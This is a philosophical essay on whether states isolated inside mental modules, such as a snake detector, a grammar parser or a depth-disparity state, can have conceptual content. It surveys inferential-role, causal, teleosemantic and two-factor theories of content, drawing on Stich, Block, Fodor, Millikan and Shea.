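# Whether representations isolated inside a mental module can have conceptual content

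## The question and the terms it needs

Cognitive scientists often describe the mind as a collection of partly separate systems, each with its own task, and say that states inside these systems stand for things such as edges, nouns, faces and distances. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret these descriptions. Many of these states are used inside one system, and the rest of the mind cannot reason with them. It is an open question whether such a state can stand for a noun or a face in the way that a thought about one does.

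A walker who believes there is a snake on the path can infer that there is an animal on the path, that it may bite, and that she should call back her dog, which is running ahead. If she has heard that a neighbour lost his python last week, she may decide to ring him. Suppose her visual system also contains a fast detector, no doubt simpler than anything in a real brain, that fires at the same snake and can only make her flinch. Its firing does not combine with what she knows about the dog or the neighbour. Yet a scientist who recorded from it might well label it "snake", the same word that comes to mind for the belief. Do both states mean "snake"?

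### Representation, content and concept

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The walker's belief is a representation, and it is wrong if the thing on the path is a garden hose. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan starts from a looser definition of representations as "mediating states of an intelligent system that carry information", and then asks what carrying information amounts to. The question matters because tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks the rings could be mistaken about it.

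A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. In a handwritten note that reads "back at six", the ink is the vehicle and the content is that the writer will be back at six. A text message could have the same content with a different vehicle. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, compares mental representations to words on a page and data packets in a fibre-optic cable, which are physical things that carry meaning. Two scientists could therefore agree on every fact about the detector's vehicle (which cells fire, when, and what they cause) and still disagree about whether it has the content "snake".

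A concept is a reusable component of thought. The walker uses the concept SNAKE when she thinks that there is a snake on the path, and again when she thinks that snakes are reptiles or that her brother is afraid of snakes. (Capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the animal.) Having a concept takes more than sorting things into categories. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but, as Shea points out, a person can hear /r/ without having a representation of that sound that could be used in deliberate thinking. Shea also distinguishes a concept from what he calls a conception, the information a thinker uses to sort and reason about the things the concept refers to. The walker's conception of snakes might include that they are cold-blooded and perhaps, wrongly, that they are slimy.

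Conceptual content is content that a subject can have in mind only by possessing the concepts needed to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) illustrates the idea with the belief that one's car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that would misstate the belief's content, because the car's owner does not think of the car that way. Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if the subject lacks the concepts a theorist would use to state it. The usual examples come from the early stages of vision. David Marr's computational theory of vision includes states that register zero-crossings, a concept very few people have. Zero-crossings are places where the values in a filtered image change sign, and they tend to mark edges.

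### Inferences and modules

The inferential role of a state is the pattern of inferences that lead to it and from it. Someone who thinks that a thing is a whale will tend to infer that it is a mammal, and that tendency is a small part of the thought's inferential role. The walker could arrive at her belief by looking, by hearing a warning from another walker, or by finding a freshly shed skin, and from it she could infer the conclusions about the animal, the bite and the dog. Most of the inferences in a role are never drawn.

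A step in reasoning is truth-preserving if it cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as in "That is a whale, and all whales are mammals, so that is a mammal." Much good reasoning is not truth-preserving. It may be sensible to reason "Every snake I have met in this wood was harmless, so this one is harmless," but this snake could still be dangerous. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) takes logical reasoning to be philosophers' standard case of thinking. He describes it as a sequence of steps between thoughts built like sentences, and adds that the steps need not be deductive.

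A module is, roughly, a processing system that serves one kind of task and exchanges little information with the rest of the mind. A standard candidate is the system that works out the grammatical structure of a heard sentence. The word has several uses, and Samuels (2026) warns in *Modularity* against confusing them. Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book set the terms of the debate, lists features that include speed, automatic operation and restricted access to information. On his account, a module has most of these features to a significant degree, so a system can be more or less modular. Noam Chomsky uses the word almost interchangeably with "faculty" and "mental organ". Evolutionary psychologists mean a system with a specific evolved function, which need not be isolated. An argument that starts from isolation therefore has to be about modules of roughly Fodor's kind.

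Two restrictions isolate a module's representations. Encapsulation limits what the module can take in from the subject's other information while it works, so fewer inferences can lead to a state inside it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, look unequal even after the viewer has measured them, because her knowledge of their length does not reach the system that makes them look that way. Inaccessibility limits what the rest of the mind can take from a module's intermediate states, so fewer inferences can start from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the example of understanding speech, which probably involves a long series of representations of sounds, words, syntax and finally the meaning of what the speaker said, of which only the last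 reaches consciousness.

### States of a person and states of a part

The walker herself believes that there is a snake. The detector is a part of her, and she does not believe, notice or conclude anything merely because it fires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this contrast with examples. In everyday speech, people say that a person recognises a famous painting or judges the winner of a competition. Cognitive scientists also say that the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, recognises faces, and that the early visual system judges depth from the difference between the two retinal images. Descriptions of the whole person are called personal-level, and descriptions of a part are called subpersonal. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969.

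Some philosophers think that subpersonal descriptions are a mistake. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker accused cognitive psychology of ascribing to a part what is true only of the whole, like saying that a clock's spring tells the time. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, that this is a surprising empirical discovery, and that the likeness is close enough to justify extending those words to them.

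The distinction between person and part is not the same as the distinction between conscious and unconscious. Most English speakers put adjectives in the right order ("cute old purple house") without being aware of how they do it, and it is still natural to credit the speaker as a whole with the ability. An unconscious state can also have conceptual content. A person believes that the earth goes round the sun even when she isn't thinking about it, and she could not believe it without the concepts EARTH and SUN.

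Dennett's personal/subpersonal distinction concerns what we are ascribing a state to. It differs from the distinction Stich (1978) drew in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* between beliefs and subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. Stich's distinction concerns what the state can do and whether the subject has access to it. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, observes that philosophers of psychology often presume the two distinctions are equivalent.

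The choice of examples matters because the person may or may not have the relevant concept. The ordinary speaker whose language system registers nouns may well lack the concept NOUN, but the walker has the concept SNAKE and uses it in her belief. If the detector's state lacks the content of that concept, the reason must be that her having the concept makes no difference to the detector.

### The argument

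With these terms the case against conceptual content in isolated states takes four steps.

1. A state has the content of a concept only if it takes part in the inferences characteristic of that concept.
2. The design of a module keeps the states inside it out of most inferences.
3. The steps that those states do take part in are few, and often do not preserve truth.
4. So those states lack that conceptual content.

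Step 1 is a claim about what gives a concept its content. It belongs to a family of theories that *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* describes as explaining what mental representations are about by their role in inference and closely related processes. Other theories of content don't require a concept to have such a role. Step 1 also leaves open which inferences are characteristic of a concept. The walker could stop believing that snakes are slimy and still think about snakes with the same concept, but it is less clear that she could if she refused to infer that a snake is an animal.

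Step 2 rests on a comparison with belief. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help support an inference to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose the walker believes that if there is a snake on this path, then her guidebook is out of date. If she also believes there is a snake on the path, she can conclude that the guidebook is out of date. The detector's firing alone makes her flinch but doesn't allow her to draw that conclusion.

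The most similar published argument moves almost directly from isolation to the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker's internal representations of grammatical rules are insulated from the rest of her beliefs in a way "fundamentally incompatible with the holistic nature of conceptual contents". "Holistic" here means that the content of one concept depends on its links with many others. Anyone who accepts a strong enough holism has little need of step 3.

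Step 2 covers most inferences, not all, so a defender of the detector might reply that the few remaining links are the ones that matter. Step 3 is meant to block this reply by showing that those links are of the wrong sort. Its standard comes from first-order logic, the ordinary formal logic of "all", "some" and "not". *Are our Brains Subcutaneous Machines of Truth-Optimization?* notes that accounts that fix the content of beliefs by their inferential role usually assume that human inference has this structure, then argues that the assumption is hard to sustain. By that standard, the step from "there is a long, thin, curved shape" to "there is a snake" fails, however rarely the detector is wrong in practice. The link from the firing to the flinch fails for a different reason, which is that a flinch is neither true nor false and so is not a conclusion.

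The word "often" in step 3 needs care because ordinary reasoning is not always truth-preserving either. Stich says explicitly that not all our inferences are logically valid. The step counts against modules in particular only if it describes a difference between their processing and everyday thinking, rather than a shortcoming they share.

### Three conclusions

People who say that the detector "doesn't really have the concept of a snake" can mean three different things. To tell them apart, suppose that the detector fires at the garden hose and the walker flinches.

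Someone who thinks that the detector's state has no content will say that nothing in it was mistaken, because a cause had its usual effect and "snake" is only a convenient label. John McDowell holds a view of this kind about subpersonal states in general, whose content he regards as merely "as if", and John Searle has argued for the same conclusion. It is easy to move to this position from a weaker one. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that scientists can explain many highly encapsulated processes, including early perceptual ones, as computation, without mentioning what the states involved are about. But he does not infer that such states are about nothing. The same state might have a content that is unnecessary for explaining one process and indispensable for explaining another.

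A second view is that the state has nonconceptual content, which does not require the detector to have the concept SNAKE. The content might be something like "thin coiled thing, low down, just ahead", as long as we don't assume that the detector has the concepts THIN and COILED either. If that is the content, the detector was right about the hose. Other proposals about its nonconceptual content would make it wrong, but all of them allow the detector to be right or wrong, unlike the view that the state has no content.

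The detector's state may also have the same content as the belief and differ in what the walker's mind can do with it. In that case, the detector was wrong about the hose in the same way she would have been if she had believed it was a snake. Stich comes close to this position when he says that we can assign quite ordinary contents to subdoxastic states once we stop treating them as beliefs. Richard Heck's distinction between the "state view" and the "content view" of nonconceptual representation also allows for it. On the state view, two states can have the same type of content although only one of them requires its subject to possess the relevant concepts. *Yes, We Can* reports the resulting objection that the standard arguments for nonconceptual content show at most that a subject can be in certain states without having the concepts, which doesn't establish what kind of content those states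 have. José Luis Bermúdez finds the state view unstable because it needs to explain why one state requires concepts and another does not, and the natural explanation is that their contents differ.

Anyone who thinks that the detector's content is the same as the belief's must deny step 4. They can do so by rejecting step 1, while still accepting the claims about isolation in steps 2 and 3. The argument does not decide between the other two views. Concluding from step 4 that the detector's state has no content at all requires the further premise that all content is conceptual.

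## Whether a representation's content depends on its inferences

Step 1 of the argument makes inferences a condition of having a concept's content. Philosophers who accept something like it usually hold conceptual role semantics, also called inferential role semantics. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, equates a representation's meaning with its role in the agent's cognitive life, including perception, thought and decision-making. He treats the theory as extending the older idea that a word's meaning is its use, so that "use" covers symbols inside a brain or a computer as well as words in conversation.

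### Meaning as a role

Block traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, discusses a version that William Lycan took from Sellars. On this version, a state in someone's head is a thought that broccoli causes erysipelas (a skin infection) if it plays about the same part in her reasoning as the sentence "Broccoli causes erysipelas" plays in ours. What the state looks like doesn't matter. To show why, Stich imagines that people's beliefs appear as English sentences on a tiny screen inside their heads. On Otto's screen, "It's raining" appears whenever it snows. Otto plainly believes that it is snowing, since the sentence sits among others such as "Rain is white", it never leads him to open his umbrella, and he puts it into words as "Es schneit", German for "It's snowing".

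The example rules out an account of content based on shape, but it doesn't show that content depends on inference rather than on other kinds of cause. Otto's sentence has the inferential links to other beliefs that we would expect of a belief about snow, and snow also causes it. The isolated snake detector responds to snakes as Otto's sentence responds to snow, but it has no such links.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, holds that a conceptual role includes only the causal relations that mediate inference, decision-making and the like. He compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes the causes and effects connected with human dining but not the effects herring have on what they eat and what eats them.

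His example is an arrow in an internal code, as in the stored sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" provided that this sentence interacts with others in the right way. Together with "Felix is a cat", it should tend to produce "Felix is an animal". Together with "Felix is not an animal", it should tend to block "Felix is a cat" and produce its negation. When the system is trying to determine whether Felix is an animal, it should tend to start a search for "Felix is a cat". These are only tendencies, so the arrow can have its meaning even if questions about Felix never come up.

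Gilbert Harman, who did much to revive the theory after Sellars, counted the objects that a person sees and handles as part of a conceptual role, whereas Block counts only what happens inside the body. On Harman's version, the detector's role includes the snakes that set it off and the movement that follows. On Block's, it includes only an incoming signal and an outgoing command, and it is doubtful that either mediates an inference. A state with hardly any inferences can therefore still have a role, and a theorist who starts from roles needs a further reason to require inferences.

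### Mrs T and the missing neighbours

If content depends on inferential links, a state that loses its links should lose its content. Stich's next chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. President McKinley's assassination in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she would still explain its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She forgot how the Senate differs from the House, then what a president does, then who George Washington was. Stich reconstructs a conversation from some weeks before her death. She still answers that McKinley was assassinated, but she cannot say whether he is alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

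Did she still believe that McKinley was assassinated? Nearly everyone Stich asked was sure that she did not.

Stich then imagines an idealised case in which the illness erased her beliefs one by one but left her powers of reasoning alone. The surviving sentence about McKinley would keep all its causal potential, and if someone could restore her beliefs about death and murder, it would combine with them as before. So if a belief is identified by what it would do in combination with other beliefs, she still has this one. Stich concludes that when we say what people believe, we also take account of their other beliefs at the time.

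In his example, Mrs T's sentence has kept its inferential capacities, but the beliefs it would combine with are gone. In the detector's case, the walker has plenty of beliefs about snakes, but the detector's firing cannot combine with them. Someone who thinks that potential role fixes content can therefore say that Mrs T's sentence still has its content and that the firing never had any. Someone who accepts the popular verdict on Mrs T needs a further condition, that the subject must actually hold some of the related beliefs. The walker meets that condition but the module alone does not, so before applying it we would have to decide whose beliefs count.

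Stich would be "very uncomfortable" resting his case on such intuitions, because people's judgements about imagined believers shift with the framing of the question. These judgements also don't follow the number of inferential links in any simple way. If someone tells Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we would naturally say that both come to believe the same thing, even though the routes by which they could have reached that belief differ enormously. This suggests that a state can lose many of the routes into it and keep its content, in which case the argument would have to rest more on inaccessibility than on encapsulation. But the comparison is limited, because Keller could still infer her belief from almost anything else she knew.

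Stich's intuitions about other cases are mixed. When his eight-year-old son asserts that E = mc², Stich is strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief is radically different from a physicist's, but he finds it harder to say whether we share beliefs about hydrogen with scientists of the distant future. His explanation, later summarised in *Reply to Egan*, is that ascriptions of content are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer, and depend partly on how similar the subject's beliefs are to those of the person describing her. He also refuses to say what the content of Mrs T's state is, because he thinks the question makes no sense until someone defines "content". If he is right, the intuition about Mrs T is evidence about how we describe people, and we would need another argument to get from it to a theory of what internal states represent.

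### Every inference or only some

Mrs T had lost almost everything, but the smaller differences between most people also make trouble for step 1. From "that is an adder", a herpetologist can infer many things that the walker cannot. If every inference contributes to content, they never think the same thing about adders. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, say it follows from this sort of holism that no two people ever share a belief, nobody can translate anything, and nobody can change her mind. Block (1998), in *Holism*, explains why changing one's mind is a problem. Suppose I accept the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later reject it. My change of view alters the inferences that the sentence takes part in, and so alters its meaning, which implies that what I rejected is not what I had accepted.

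A holist reaches step 4 because the detector's firing and the walker's belief have different inferential roles. But by the same reasoning, her belief differs in content from that of the neighbour with the missing python. The module's isolation then gives no special reason to expect a difference in content, since states that are not isolated differ in content too.

On a less extreme theory, which Block calls molecularism, only some inferences contribute to meaning. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, might depend on the inferences to "man" and "never married" but not on the inference to "dislikes commitment". Such a theory needs a principle for choosing which inferences count. The traditional one is the distinction between analytic claims, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic claims, which also depend on how the world is. W. V. Quine's criticisms convinced many philosophers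 that there is no principled line between the two. Some then argue that, without such a line, a theorist who counts any inference must count them all. Block replies that there is no principled line between bald and not bald either, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore concede that slippery slope arguments of this kind often lead from true premises to false conclusions.

They put more weight on an argument from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Without this principle, they argue, it would be very hard to explain how speakers can understand an open-ended range of new sentences. But inferential roles don't seem to follow it. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", although neither "brown" nor "cow" licenses that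 inference. The inferential role of the phrase therefore depends on more than the roles of its parts, so if meanings are compositional, they are not inferential roles.

Hartry Field's version of the theory faces the same objection. It defines a thought's role by the probability the thinker would give it in light of each other thought, but the probabilities for the parts of a concept like "brown cow" do not determine the probability for the whole. Suppose Ann thinks the county has 1,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, including ten brown cows. She thinks nine of the brown cows are fierce and nothing else in either group is dangerous. She gives a 0.9% chance that a given cow is dangerous, 0.09% for a brown thing, and 90% for a brown cow. Ben agrees with her except that he thinks there are 100 brown cows, nine of them fierce. He gives the same chances as Ann for a cow and a brown thing, but 9%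 for a brown cow.

A defender could restore compositionality by counting only analytic inferences, such as the one from "cow" to "animal". McCullagh points out that the objection is aimed at theorists who want to count many more inferences than these. The defence also relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked, and it may be circular, since it explains meaning by analytic inference and analytic inference by meaning. Block's 1986 paper adds the practical worry that the plausible analytic inferences from "cat" are much the same as those from "dog", so the two words would have the same meaning.

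Two proposals try to avoid the choice between all inferences and a privileged few. Block suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, but admits that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar. Fodor and Lepore reply that compositionality would then also be a matter of degree, and a speaker would only "sort of" understand a new sentence. David Lewis suggested that a state needs only most of the relevant inferences. For example, if three inferences are closely tied to the meaning of "if", any two of them are enough for a state to have that meaning.

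For isolated states, degrees of similarity would turn the yes-or-no condition in step 1 into a scale, with the detector's firing somewhere near the bottom. Lewis's proposal keeps the condition but makes the result depend on what is on the list. On either approach, the theorist cannot assume that a module lacks the inferences that matter. The characteristic inferences of NOUN, for example, presumably include the steps from "this word is a noun" to "it can follow 'the'" and "it may have a plural". A parser has to carry out very similar steps, but an ordinary speaker, who may never have thought about nouns, cannot carry them out in conscious reasoning. On a theory that counts only a few inferences, the states of her parser might be better candidates for having the content of NOUN than any of her beliefs.

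### A circuit for "and"

AND is a good test case for such a theory because people hardly disagree about its characteristic inferences. According to Christopher Peacocke, a thinker possesses AND if she finds three kinds of step "primitively compelling" and does so because of their form. One step goes from *p* together with *q* to "*p* and *q*" (the introduction rule). The other two go from "*p* and *q*" to *p* and to *q* respectively (the elimination rules). A step is primitively compelling if its appeal doesn't depend on the thinker having derived it from something else.

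Suppose a circuit inside a module reads and writes strings in a small store. When it finds two strings, it can write a third that joins them with the mark #. When it finds a string with # in the middle, it can write either half separately. It does nothing else with #. Does # mean "and"?

If the circuit's steps preserve truth, they give "#" the truth table for "and", even if the circuit has no connection with beliefs about anything else. When *p* and *q* are both true, the introduction rule guarantees that "*p* # *q*" is true. When at least one of them is false, "*p* # *q*" must be false, because otherwise an elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood.

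The derivation assumes, however, that the system accepts the strings in the store. Suppose instead that the store lists claims the system has rejected. The circuit then goes from rejecting *p* and rejecting *q* to rejecting "*p* # *q*", and from rejecting "*p* # *q*" to rejecting each half. These steps are correct for "or", because "*p* or *q*" is false exactly when *p* and *q* are both false. The wiring is the same in both cases, so whether # means "and" or "or" depends on what other parts of the system do with the strings.

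Suppose the module produces sentences in a language with grammatical gender, and its store contains "the word is plural # the word is feminine". If the next stage responds by choosing an ending that is both plural and feminine, it is treating the string as accepted and # as "and". That one use, inside the same module, seems enough to give the circuit the content of conjunction, even though the circuit has nothing like the inferential integration of a belief.

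Peacocke's condition applies to thinkers, who must find certain inferences compelling. Since a circuit finds nothing compelling, a philosopher who emphasizes this requirement can deny that the circuit possesses AND. But the circuit would then fail the condition because it is not a thinker, however many inferences it draws, so the denial does not support step 1. A state's having the content of conjunction also differs from someone's possessing the concept. Possession may require an ability to use the concept across many thoughts, as Evans's Generality Constraint demands.

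The result for AND does not extend to SNAKE. The rules for "and" apply whatever *p* and *q* are about, so a circuit can follow them without being connected to any particular thing in the world. No comparable list of rules distinguishes snakes from eels or legless lizards, so it is natural to think that part of the content of a concept like SNAKE comes from a connection with actual snakes.

### Content from causes

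Jerry Fodor rejected every version of conceptual role semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* notes that he called his alternative informational atomism. On this view, a mental symbol means *dog* because of a lawful causal connection between dogs and occurrences of the symbol, and its relations to other symbols play no part in giving it that meaning. Fodor and Lepore observe that, on theories of this type, a language could contain a word for dogs and no other words. Fodor even allowed that there could be a mind with only one belief, so on his view isolation does not by itself prevent a representation from having content.

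A causal theory has to explain how a state can be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means *dog or horse*, and there was no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution was that the causal connections depend on one another asymmetrically. Horses trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if horses never did.

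By Fodor's test, the detector's firing represents a long, thin, curved shape, so it was accurate when the garden hose caused it. Both the snake and the hose set the detector off because they have that shape. If snakes had a different shape, they would no longer set it off, but hoses still would. The detector's response to hoses therefore doesn't depend on its response to snakes, and both depend on its response to the shape.

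The walker's belief differs because she has other ways of finding out about snakes. If snakes changed their shape, she could learn of it from a neighbour or a book, and her concept would remain connected to them. Shea describes the role of such knowledge in externalist theories, which hold that facts outside the thinker help to fix what her concepts refer to. This knowledge mediates the connection between the concept and the world, but it does not constitute the reference. Inference can therefore matter a great deal even if Fodor is right that content does not consist in it. Isolation restricts a state's content without removing it, because a state with one route to the world can represent only what that route can track.

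The theory has difficulties of its own. Landau and Keren point out that a causal path from a dog to a brain state also runs through reflected light and an image on the retina, so we need a reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image. Critics have also asked what makes the dependence asymmetric, if not the fact that the state already means *dog*. Gottlob Frege raised an older objection. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but a person can deny without contradicting herself that they are the same thing, so meaning seems to involve more than a relation to an object.

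### Content from functions

Teleosemantics explains a state's content by its function instead of its causes. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representation by looking at the systems that use a state, which she called its consumers. A state represents the condition that must hold for its consumers to do their job in the normal way. The detector's consumer is the mechanism that makes the walker flinch. Flinching protected her ancestors when a snake was in front of them, so the firing represents a snake. When the hose set off the detector, the firing was therefore wrong. It would have been wrong even if nine out of ten firings were false alarms, provided the rest prevented enough bites to explain why people have the detector.

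Karen Neander instead appealed to the function of the system that produces the state. Toads will snap at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise like a worm. She argued that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to small, elongated, moving things, and that its state represents such things, although the response evolved because they were usually food. By the same reasoning, the detector represents a thin coiled thing, so it represented the hose correctly.

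Millikan and Neander agree that an isolated state can have content and be wrong. They disagree about which content it has, and the facts about evolution do not obviously settle the matter, since selection favoured both responding to the shape and avoiding the snake. Both theories face a difficulty because they make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate has the same internal organisation as a person but no evolutionary past, so on the classical versions of the theory its states have no content, even though it talks as a person does.

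Shea's 2018 theory still ties content to success, but less closely to evolution. He designed it for representations below the level of the whole person, so isolated states are among its central cases. A system has what he calls a task function if it reliably produces an outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, partly because the outcome was beneficial in the past. Both natural selection and learning can establish task functions. A state inside the system represents the condition in the world whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system performs its task.

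Suppose the detector belongs to a system whose task is to avoid bites. Its firing correlates with snakes, with coiled shapes and with patterns on the retina. Of these, the correlation with snakes explains why flinching was beneficial, because snakes cause the bites. The firing therefore represents a snake, or something close to it. An earlier stage of the same system might register curvature, and there the explanation would mention curvature, because later stages use that information to work out what is ahead. Two states in one module can thus have different contents even though neither is available for general reasoning. But if the detector responds only to a single view of a snake, and always with the same twitch, the outcome may not be robust enough to count as a task, and Shea would then have no reason to ascribe content to the detector.

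Shea accepts part of the objection from history. Landau and Keren report that, on his view, the swamp creature has no settled representational content at first but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Another difficulty is that "snake", "venomous snake" and "dangerous thing of that shape" may explain the detector's success about equally well. Shea tolerates some indeterminacy of content in simple systems, so a scientist's label for a state can be more exact than the state's content.

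### Two factors

On Millikan's theory, and probably on Shea's, the detector's firing and the walker's belief are both correct only if there is a snake ahead. Whether they have the same content then depends on whether content includes anything besides that condition. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block argues that meaning has an internal component, conceptual role, which is wholly inside the head, and an external component, which relates the representation to what it refers to or to its truth conditions. Block leaves open what determines the external component, so a causal theory could explain it.

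Block motivates the division between internal and external components with two sentences, "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block says them, both attribute the same property to the same man. But if he thinks he is Napoleon, only the first belief will make him jump out of the way. The internal component explains this difference in behaviour, and the external one explains why the sentences are true in the same circumstances.

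On the two-factor view, the detector's firing could have the same external component as the walker's belief and an almost entirely different internal one. A defender of the argument and a defender of the detector might then both be right, each about one component. This is attractive, but a two-factor theorist still has to say which differences in conceptual role matter. If you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I don't, do we mean different things by "tiger"? What if you infer "animal" and I don't? Block calls sameness of conceptual role "the crucial question" for his theory and does not claim to have answered it.

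Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that something semantic remains when you take away a meaning's relation to the world. He compared this to thinking that redness without colour would be colourless redness. Block regards the dispute as verbal and is willing to call conceptual role a determinant of meaning. One could similarly question whether the detector's firing has content, since it has a relation to the world but almost no conceptual role. Fodor would say that it does, because he thought content consists entirely in the relation to the world.

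The table applies each theory to the moment when the garden hose triggers the detector. The example is invented, and a defender of one of these theories might dispute how the table applies it.

| Theory | Can an isolated state have content? | What the firing means | Was it wrong about the hose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every inference counts | At most a content of its own, which no belief shares | Not what the belief means | Inferences alone don't settle it |
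| Only some inferences count | Yes, if the module contains the right ones, as it may for AND or NOUN | Not "snake", since it leads to no inference such as "animal" | Inferences alone don't settle it |
| Fodor's causal theory | Yes | A long, thin, curved shape | No |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Yes | A snake | Yes |
| Neander's teleosemantics | Yes | A thin coiled thing | No |
| Shea's task functions | Yes, if the system has a task function | Probably a snake | Probably |
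| Block's two factors | It can have the external component, with little or no conceptual role | Depends on what fixes the external component | Depends on the same thing |

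## How the mind's architecture separates some states from belief

The snake detector is isolated only by stipulation. Step 2 of the argument makes a similar claim about states in real minds, so it needs evidence and a way to tell isolated states from beliefs. Stich's 1978 paper gives three examples of isolated states and two features that distinguish them from beliefs.

### Three states that are not beliefs

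Stich begins with a speaker who has never studied grammar. After hearing a few sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", she can sort new ones consistently but cannot explain how. Stich supposes that a mechanism in her mind draws on stored information about her language. For simplicity he treats this information as a set of rules, though he suspects it takes another form. The states that store it help cause her belief that a sentence is grammatical, but he thinks it intuitively obvious that they are not themselves beliefs.

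His second example is depth perception. Béla Julesz filled a 100-by-100 grid at random with black and white dots, so that no single pattern contained any clue to depth. People saw no depth when each eye viewed an identical copy, but when Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of or behind the rest, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or the ears. The viewers could not say why. Their visual systems must have measured the difference in position between matching dots in the two images (the disparity), and so presumably contained states that represented it.

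In the third example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally couldn't identify any specific difference between the two. Something in them had registered pupil size and influenced their judgement.

### Two marks of belief

Stich's first mark of belief is access to consciousness. If we ask a cooperative adult whether something she believes is so, she will generally say yes. Even if she is paralysed or prefers to keep quiet, the question will usually bring the belief to mind. A speaker has no such access to the rules of her grammar. Stich remarks that if she did, grammars would be far easier to write. Julesz's viewers likewise had access to the apparent depth but not to the disparities.

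Hess's subjects are a harder case, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked. In that respect they resemble a woman who isn't thinking about her mother's maiden name until somebody asks for it. Stich holds that she had a belief about the name all along, whereas a question about the pupils would cause a subject to form a new belief. He explains the difference by his second mark of belief, inferential integration.

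The clearest illustration involves Noam Chomsky. Suppose you come to believe that if a certain grammatical rule *r* holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if your own language system stores *r*, you won't conclude that he is mistaken. But if you believed *r*, even wrongly, you probably would. Similarly, a linguist who believes that no rule of a certain kind has some feature may give up that generalisation when he comes to believe in a rule that has it. Merely storing the rule, as every speaker of the language does on Stich's assumption, would not lead him to give it up.

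The same test separates Hess's subjects from people who know about the pupils. Someone who believes that the pupils and the earlobes are larger in one photograph can infer that several features are larger in it. A subject who has noticed only the earlobes will probably not infer this, although a state inside him registers the larger pupils.

Gilbert Harman had argued that perception is inference all the way from the retina, and that the states involved are therefore beliefs. Stich is largely willing to accept that subdoxastic states take part in inferences, but he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can. He separates the two by how many inferential routes they have and how varied those routes are, so isolation is a matter of degree. The table compares a disparity state with a belief about the same fact, that a dot's image on the left retina lies five seconds of arc (a tiny angle) further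 towards the nose than the matching image on the right retina.

| | The disparity state | The belief |
|---|---|---|
| What can lead to it | Light on the two retinas, and earlier states that match up the dots; most likely no beliefs | The word of a trusted informant, readings on an instrument, or almost any belief *p* together with "if *p*, the dot is displaced" |
| What it can lead to | Beliefs about which dots look nearer, and perhaps about a few other aspects of the scene | Almost any belief, given suitable further beliefs |

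The stored rule has slightly more varied effects than the disparity state, since it contributes to beliefs about what people have said as well as beliefs about which sentences are grammatical. The snake detector produces only a flinch, so it is more isolated than any of Stich's examples. A conclusion about the detector therefore does not automatically apply to the states that psychologists study, which help produce beliefs.

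Stich suspects that access and integration go together for a reason, but he doesn't know what it is. Martin Davies adds a third mark of belief, which is having the concepts needed to state its content. Step 2 of the argument depends only on integration. A state that nobody could report would be no problem for a theory of content based on inference, as long as it could combine freely with other states.

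### Barriers in two directions

Jerry Fodor's theory of modules offers an explanation for the isolation that Stich describes. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) starts from the blink reflex. Even if you are certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, you will blink if he jabs a finger at it fast enough. The reflex is unintelligent because it involves no inference and takes no account of what you believe or want. Fodor argues that perception involves inference, as thought does, because it draws conclusions that go beyond the stimulus, but that it resembles the blink in taking no account of what you believe or want.

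Fodor argues that a module can use some background information without having access to all of it. The visual system, for example, must use background information to infer the layout of a room from a pair of flat images, but that information need not come from the viewer's beliefs. Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The parser's database contains a grammar, and the visual system's contains principles that connect retinal images with solid objects.

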